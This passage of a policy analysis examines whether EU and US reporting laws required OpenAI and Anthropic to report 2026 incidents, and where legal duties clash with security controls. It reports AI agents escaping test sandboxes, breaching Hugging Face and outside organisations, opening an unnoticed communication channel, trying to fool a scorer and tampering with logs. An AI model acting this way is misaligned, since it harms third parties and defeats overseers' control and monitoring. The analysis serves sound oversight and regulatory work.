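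The wiki incident doesn't fit any of the legal triggers well. Nobody stole anything, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. If the agents bypassed a login, the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches might apply, but it would be hard to call a breach of an abandoned website serious. The cybersecurity laws fit even less well. Yet the agents set up their own communication channel and nobody noticed for two months, which is a better early sign of a loss of control than many break-ins are.

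Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* stated that OpenAI had not reported the incident, and linked to Euractiv's earlier article on the same warning from the Commission. One of the two outlets may have misunderstood which incident the Commission meant. If OpenAI filed a report, it was probably voluntary, and it reached the Commission months after the event.

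Euractiv reported mainly on another case. Independent researchers said that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. A Commission spokesman confirmed that the AI Office knew of the case but had received no formal report. OpenAI decides which account to act on, and even if it accepted the researchers' account, the code does not clearly cover attempted attacks.

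Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as one of the two cases from the summer that the Commission is examining. Anthropic has signed the code, so if the breaches were serious, the cyberattack category applies to it as it did to OpenAI. The research exclusion could matter more here, depending on whether the model was already on the EU market. The three organisations would have had their own NIS2 and GDPR duties, depending on their size, sector and losses.

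### What the Commission has done since

So far the Commission has only asked questions. It was in contact with both companies by the end of July, and its August requests to more than 30 developers covered security. According to Constantin, Henna Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that one topic was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. A few days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Some lawyers still say the Act does not cover them.

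In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a report from the news site Rapporteur. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Four months after the breach, the AI Office still had to ask the developers for a basic count of incidents. Mandatory reports would have supplied one if the reporting triggers had covered these events.

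In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers call on the Commission to use its other powers, including model evaluations, fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify what developers say about themselves. An evaluation would be a sensible next step for Sol, which the Act clearly covers. The AI Office would probably have to establish that the Act covers the research model before examining it.

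### The American laws

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and three US states have laws on reporting AI incidents: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the Hugging Face breach against all three for the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation. The laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories.

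Three of California's categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The theft of model weights is reportable there only if it results in death or injury, which is far narrower than the EU code.

The fourth category does not require harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena went through the conditions in July and found each of them uncertain:

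- **Deception.** The models got around restrictions to obtain stolen answers, but it was not known whether they had tried to hide this. They might simply have used every available means to solve the task.
- **The evaluation.** ExploitGym measures hacking ability and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
- **Catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition, because the breach caused limited financial harm, no injuries, and nothing close to the mass harm the laws have in mind.

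They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The August findings weaken that conclusion. The agents tried to fool the scoring system and tamper with logs, which looks much more like deceiving their developer, although tricking a test's scorer is not quite the same as subverting the company's monitoring. OpenAI itself also called the breach a "warning shot" that showed how loss-of-control incidents could happen, which makes it harder to deny any increase in catastrophic risk. By late August, it looked more likely than not that OpenAI owed California a report.

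The change also illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection. A company must establish deception and increased risk before it has to report, which usually requires an investigation. The duty to report therefore arises only after the company has found out what the report was supposed to reveal.

California requires a report to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Counting from 20 July, the 15-day deadline would have been 4 August. New York allows 72 hours, but its law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, so even a timely report would have contained less than OpenAI's public announcement.

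US federal law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents. Listed companies must disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, but Hugging Face and OpenAI were both private in July. JFrog is listed, but a flaw in its product on a customer's server may not count as an incident in its own systems. A 2022 act on critical infrastructure provides for reports within 72 hours, but it binds companies only through a rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which missed its October 2025 deadline.

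Arnold and Llerena recommend making model theft and loss of control reportable even when they cause no harm. They would accept a simple initial notice, with details after the emergency, and longer deadlines for most events. The AI Office may soon know more about American laboratories than some American authorities do, and Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with non-EU countries under an agreement.

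### Which reports were owed, and what came too late

| Report on the Hugging Face breach | In July 2026 | If it happened now |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to the AI Office | Owed under the code, doubtful under the Act alone | The same, but the AI Office can impose fines |
| OpenAI to a CSIRT (NIS2) | Probably owed if it is a cloud provider | The same |
| Hugging Face to a CSIRT (NIS2) | Probably owed | The same |
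| Hugging Face to a data protection authority | Owed if personal data were at risk | The same |
| JFrog to a CSIRT and ENISA (CRA) | Not owed | Owed if the agents count as malicious actors |
| OpenAI to California | Doubtful in July, probable after the August findings | Probable |
| OpenAI to JFrog, on the flaw | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Both companies to the public | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Most of what outsiders know about the breach comes from voluntary disclosures. OpenAI's August report describes dates, causes and the company's own mistakes in far more detail than any of the mandatory forms would require. But OpenAI chose when to publish the report, which appeared 36 days after the first announcement.

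The most useful facts emerged before the break-in, but no law clearly required anyone to report them. On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June and 5 July, alerts led staff to agents misusing the company's own systems. Nobody outside the company had suffered serious harm yet, so the AI Act's list did not apply. The takeover of an internal server was perhaps a NIS2 incident, but a report on it would have covered the damaged server, not the agents' behaviour.

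A reporting duty limited to models that escape containment would have applied in late May, 46 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. The AI Office might have done little with the report, since it had a small staff and no enforcement powers yet. The larger benefit would probably have been inside OpenAI, where someone would have had to describe the May escape to a regulator and sign the description. The security team that restarted the evaluations on 7 July would then have been much more likely to know about it.

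## Where legal duties work against safety controls

Some legal duties can push a developer to weaken a control that protects the model weights or brings a dangerous incident to light. Four such conflicts stand out, though the case for them is still mostly theoretical because few public events have tested it.

| Duty | Control it may weaken | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Report exploited software flaws within 24 hours (CRA) | Keeping knowledge of an unfixed flaw to a few people | Events show strained capacity; leaks are only argued |
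| Admit evaluators, regulators and auditors (Code of Practice, AI Act, DORA contracts) | Keeping few people near the weights | Only argued |
| Delete personal data that is no longer needed (GDPR) | Keeping logs that reveal misuse | Only argued |
| Report what the company becomes aware of (all the reporting laws) | Looking hard for problems | Events show missed warnings, but not that the law caused them |

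### Reports on flaws that nobody has fixed

If attackers are exploiting a flaw in Larkfield's app, the CRA requires an early warning within 24 hours, even if Larkfield has no fix yet. The AI Act requires Larkfield to protect the flagship, and an intruder might reach its servers through the same flaw. Anyone who learns of the flaw before it is fixed could leak it or use it.

The EFF, an American digital rights group, and 56 experts from organisations such as Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro raised this objection in an open letter while lawmakers were still negotiating the CRA. The letter, in R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warns that dozens of government agencies would hold a live list of unfixed flaws. Governments might use the flaws for spying, and a break-in at one agency might expose them. A skilled person who knows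 only that a flaw exists can often reconstruct it. Software makers might also become less willing to hear from outside researchers if every report triggered notifications.

The experts wanted lawmakers either to drop the duty or to require a report only once a fix was public. They also asked for a ban on using reported flaws for surveillance or attack.

Lawmakers kept the 24 hours but added limits. The duty covers only flaws that attackers have already exploited, so at least one attacker knows about each of them. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), the CSIRT that first receives a report can also delay passing it to other countries if the danger of sharing outweighs the benefit and handling restrictions would not solve the problem. One of four further conditions must apply:

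- The manufacturer expects to have a fix within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough detail for someone to build an attack.
- A partial version gives the other CSIRTs enough to protect their countries.
- The CSIRT is acting as go-between for a researcher and the manufacturer.

A CSIRT can also withhold a report from another CSIRT that attackers have hit or that cannot keep secrets. Keeping a report from ENISA is much harder. ENISA normally gets its copy at the same time as the CSIRT (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). A manufacturer can restrict ENISA's view only in exceptional cases, and only for the 72-hour notification of a flaw. Even then, ENISA learns which product has the flaw and roughly how the exploit works.

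The early warning still comes before the fix, so the experts did not get their main request. The delegated regulation also governs only when authorities share a report, and does not limit how a government may use the flaw. No leak from the platform appears to have become public in its first twelve weeks, so the danger of exposure remains unproven.

The people who handle flaws are already under strain. An industry representative told ENISA (2026), for its July paper on frontier AI, that one organisation's entries in the public catalogue of software flaws rose from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the same quarter of 2026, and then reached about 500 a day with frontier AI tools. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, so about 4,460 were still open as far as it could tell.

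Under the Cyber Resilience Act, finding a flaw does not trigger a duty to report it, so a laboratory can discover thousands without filing anything. But if attackers exploited only one in fifty of the flaws still open, about 90 would need reporting, and several manufacturers might have to report the same flaw because they use the same component. Staff would have to enter every notification by hand.

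Better AI partly weakens the experts' objection, because secrecy protects a flaw for less time if an attacker with a capable model can find it independently. ENISA expects open-weight models to reach a level similar to that of the leading models within 9 to 12 months. But better AI also strengthens the objection. If a skilled person can find a flaw just from knowing that it exists, a less skilled person can now use a model to do the same, and a product name and a title may be enough of a hint.

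One ground for delay is that actors "with limited skills and resources" could use the report to exploit the flaw. The Commission expected such cases to be rare, but if these actors have help from a capable AI model, this ground could apply to most reports and delay could become normal.

On balance, the duty seems worth keeping, because the attackers already know about the flaw and other countries' CSIRTs can't protect their own users until they hear of it. Capacity looks like the bigger problem. ENISA warns that surges of incidents could exceed what national authorities can handle, and asks how they should set priorities when every incident meets the legal threshold. A report of a break-in at Larkfield could wait behind hundreds of routine ones. CSIRTs could agree now to read reports from the few dozen frontier developers first.

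### Outsiders near the weights

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets testing duties that conflict with its security duties. Appendix 3 requires signatories to have independent evaluators test a model, with limited exceptions. Where appropriate, evaluators receive the version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning, and internal signals that show how it computes its answers, such as activations and gradients. Appendix 4 requires signatories to limit the number of people with direct access to the weights.

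Other laws give more outsiders access. The AI Office can send its own experts, NIS2 inspectors can examine the network, and Halden's auditors can inspect the service. Suppose 40 people at Larkfield can read the weights. If three evaluation firms sent five people each, the Commission sent four and Halden sent two, and all of them could read the weights too, the total would rise to 61.

Hardly any of them would need those rights, though. The code allows several forms of access after release, and they carry very different risks.

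| Form of access | What it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| API to a version without safeguards | Testing what the model can and will do | A stolen login gives the thief a model that refuses little |
| Internal signals through a controlled interface | Checking whether the model hides something | Large amounts of raw output may help someone copy parts of the model |
| Work on the developer's premises or hardware | Deep examination, including of security | Careless handling of visitors and equipment |
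| A copy of the weights | Anything | One more copy to guard, outside the developer's control |

Evaluators can answer most questions about dangerous capabilities through an API. When they need more access, they can work on a Larkfield-owned machine that keeps all data in the room. The code also resolves some of the conflict by requiring evaluators to have their own security procedures and by not letting their right to access override the background checks that Appendix 4 requires for people who might reach the weights.

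The code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but requires a review of who can access the weights only every six months. An evaluator with direct access to the weights could therefore keep it for months after finishing the work, so such accounts should expire automatically.

Signatories need evaluators' permission to store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers. This rule stops a developer from training on the test questions or learning what the evaluators are looking for. But Larkfield may then not notice when someone else is using an evaluator's account to extract weapons advice from a model with no safeguards. The Commission's power to have logs disabled during its own evaluations creates the same risk. An independent firm could keep sealed logs and open them only if there were signs of theft or abuse.

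Publishing an evaluator's findings could cause a similar problem, since they may include a reliable way around a model's safeguards. The code lets a developer delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer if publishing would materially increase systemic risk.

No publicly known theft of model weights has happened through an outside evaluator. Outsiders' contributions are better documented. After the July breach of Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research supplied much of what is known about the agents' behaviour. Giving evaluators access conflicts with security only where a developer grants more access than the work requires.

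### Logs that must go and logs that must stay

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of the processing requires. The GDPR doesn't set a fixed period. The Code of Practice, by contrast, requires signatories to start collecting information before an incident happens, because such information is easily lost, and to keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

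In the invented blackout described earlier, Larkfield finds the attacker's conversations in April, 84 days after the February attack. If Larkfield deleted all conversations after 30 days, it would find nothing. It might never learn that its model was involved, and it would send no report to the AI Office.

The five-year rule covers only information that a signatory gathers for incident reporting, not every customer conversation, and other EU law takes precedence over it. The rule itself therefore does not conflict with the GDPR. But signatories do not know in advance which conversations will be relevant to an incident.

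The GDPR leaves room to keep conversations for safety monitoring, because preventing large-scale attacks is a legitimate purpose and Article 55 of the AI Act creates a legal duty to track serious incidents. Larkfield could keep conversations for years if its filters flag them as dangerous, and keep the rest for a few months under tight access controls. It could also replace names with pseudonyms, although the GDPR still treats such data as personal. The code mentions "privacy-preserving logging" as a monitoring method.

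Uncertainty about how long developers may keep logs probably does more harm here than the rule itself. A lawyer who can't tell whether a regulator would accept six months has a good reason to recommend 30 days. Article 19 of the AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise, but the rules for models set no period for raw logs. The European Data Protection Board could remove most of the problem by naming a period it would accept for misuse detection.

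Storing logs for longer would also be of limited help. ENISA cites research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that in 75 per cent of breaches, existing logs should have revealed the attack, but they were scattered across different tools and nobody acted on them. The same paper gives a median of 72 minutes between an intruder's entry and the removal of data, so someone would have to read the logs within about an hour to stop a typical theft.

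The GDPR's deletion duties barely conflict with keeping the logs needed to investigate loss of control, because the most important logs record what a model did during a test and usually contain little about any person. The GDPR would hardly have prevented OpenAI from keeping complete records of the agents that escaped in May. No public case shows a deletion duty hiding a dangerous incident, so the conflict remains hypothetical, and guidance could settle it.

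### The incentive not to look

Most reporting deadlines start to run when a company becomes aware of an event. Suppose Larkfield and a careless rival each have ten reportable incidents in a year, and Larkfield's monitoring catches nine while the rival's catches two. Larkfield then files nine reports, answers nine sets of questions and looks more dangerous than its rival.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They found that few systems aim both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. The AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules.

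Wei and Heim's example is only partly comparable, because it concerns voluntary reports, whereas most of the EU duties are mandatory, and their study leaves out security incidents such as the theft of weights. But a mandatory duty that starts only when a company becomes aware of a problem is still partly voluntary, because the company decides how hard to look.

The events of 2026 are consistent with the worry but do not prove it. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning did not cover the evaluations from which agents escaped, and an early warning never reached the right team. But the AI Office had no power to impose fines at the time, and OpenAI's account describes ordinary failures of coordination. A clearer example of people closing a channel because of the work reports create is curl, a widely used free, open-source tool. ENISA describes how curl shut its programme for receiving flaw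 reports in January 2026 because its maintainers could not cope with the volume, though no legal duty was involved.

The Commission can fine a provider for negligence, so a developer that chose not to monitor for incidents could still be penalised. But negligence would be hard to prove, because an outsider can't easily distinguish a company that had no incidents from one that did not look for them.

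Arnold and Llerena propose several remedies, mainly for American state laws. They want minimum requirements for risk assessments, because if a duty to report arises only from an assessment, a company has an incentive to skip it or do it badly. They also favour periodic reports. The evaluation group METR has argued that these save time and reduce the pressure to rush an assessment before a release. Companies could also anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company is worse off for finding a problem first.

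The EU is ahead of the American states on pre-release assessment and regular reporting. Signatories of the code must complete a full risk assessment before release and, with some exceptions, update the AI Office on their most capable models at least every six months. But the updates don't have to include a count of incidents, and the Commission had to request one from OpenAI and Anthropic in November. A quarterly count of escapes from test environments and cases of serious misuse would have provided one. It would also change developers' incentives, because a developer that reported zero every quarter would attract questions. Anonymity would be much harder with so few developers.

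According to act legal, the Commission has given an assurance that a report admits no wrongdoing, and a recital of the code contains the same assurance. This helps a little. Article 23 of NIS2 has a firmer rule that notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability, and the CRA has a similar one. None of these provisions grants immunity, and the AI Office could still use the facts in a report, which may be damaging, to open an evaluation. A better incentive would be a public commitment to reduce fines for companies that found and reported their own failures promptly.

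Voluntary reporting of near misses could also allow learning without assigning blame, but Markovic writes that the CRA platform will accept such reports only in a later phase.

### Warnings from employees and outsiders

People inside a company can reveal what it chose not to report. The European Commission runs a confidential tool that people who work with providers of AI models or systems can use to report possible violations. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to infringements of the Act, which protects people from retaliation for reporting them.

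That protection covers only breaches of the law, but some of the most useful warnings would describe events that broke no rule, such as the agents' first escape in May. The code also mentions people who inform authorities about systemic risks, whether or not anyone has broken the law. However, it lists not retaliating against them, along with annual reminders of the whistleblower policy, only as examples of a healthy risk culture, so a signatory could cite other evidence that its culture is healthy.

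The directive also leaves a geographical gap, because it works through the national laws of EU countries and 840 of Larkfield's 900 staff are in California. Those staff would depend mainly on American law, including the whistleblower provisions in California's SB 53.

The AI Office can also learn of problems from outsiders. It has a channel for companies that build on a model and suspect its provider of an infringement, and a complaint tool that anyone can use about the AI systems it supervises. Neither clearly suits the independent researchers who discovered OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, because they were not customers and their discovery concerned a developer's internal models. They could still write to the office, but a dedicated route for such findings would take little effort to set up.

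Extra sources are useful even when most reports come from one place. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which air traffic staff filed 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent. Outsiders contributed far more than that in the AI incidents of 2026.

### Duties that make up for each other

Victims' duty to report is the strongest example of one law compensating for another. Hugging Face probably had to notify a CSIRT of the July attack under NIS2, and that duty did not depend on OpenAI's monitoring. Hugging Face noticed the intruder within days, while OpenAI took until 20 July to recognise its own agents. A victim can therefore detect an attack even if the developer chooses not to monitor for one, but the AI Office benefits only if someone forwards the victim's report.

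Deletion duties also improve security. In the January example, the thieves took users' conversations along with the weights, and they would have taken fewer if Larkfield had deleted old ones on time. An archive of everything millions of people have asked a chatbot gives intruders another reason to enter the network.

CRA reports could help the AI Office check what developers say about themselves. ENISA suggests that the reports may help test vendors' security claims against the flaws that attackers exploit. For example, Larkfield might describe a fast repair process in its report on the flagship, while its CRA filings showed that one exploited flaw had stayed open for six weeks. The AI Office does not receive those filings automatically, but it could request copies from Larkfield under its power to demand documents. Nothing public suggests that the AI Office has done so yet.

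The AI Office could also share information with CSIRTs. Signatories already send the office estimates of when they will reach the next risk tier. If CSIRTs knew that a developer expected its models to have much stronger hacking abilities within six months, they could press hospitals and grid operators to replace old systems before then. Confidentiality rules would probably prevent the office from sharing a single company's forecast, but it could combine several forecasts and share the result without naming anyone.
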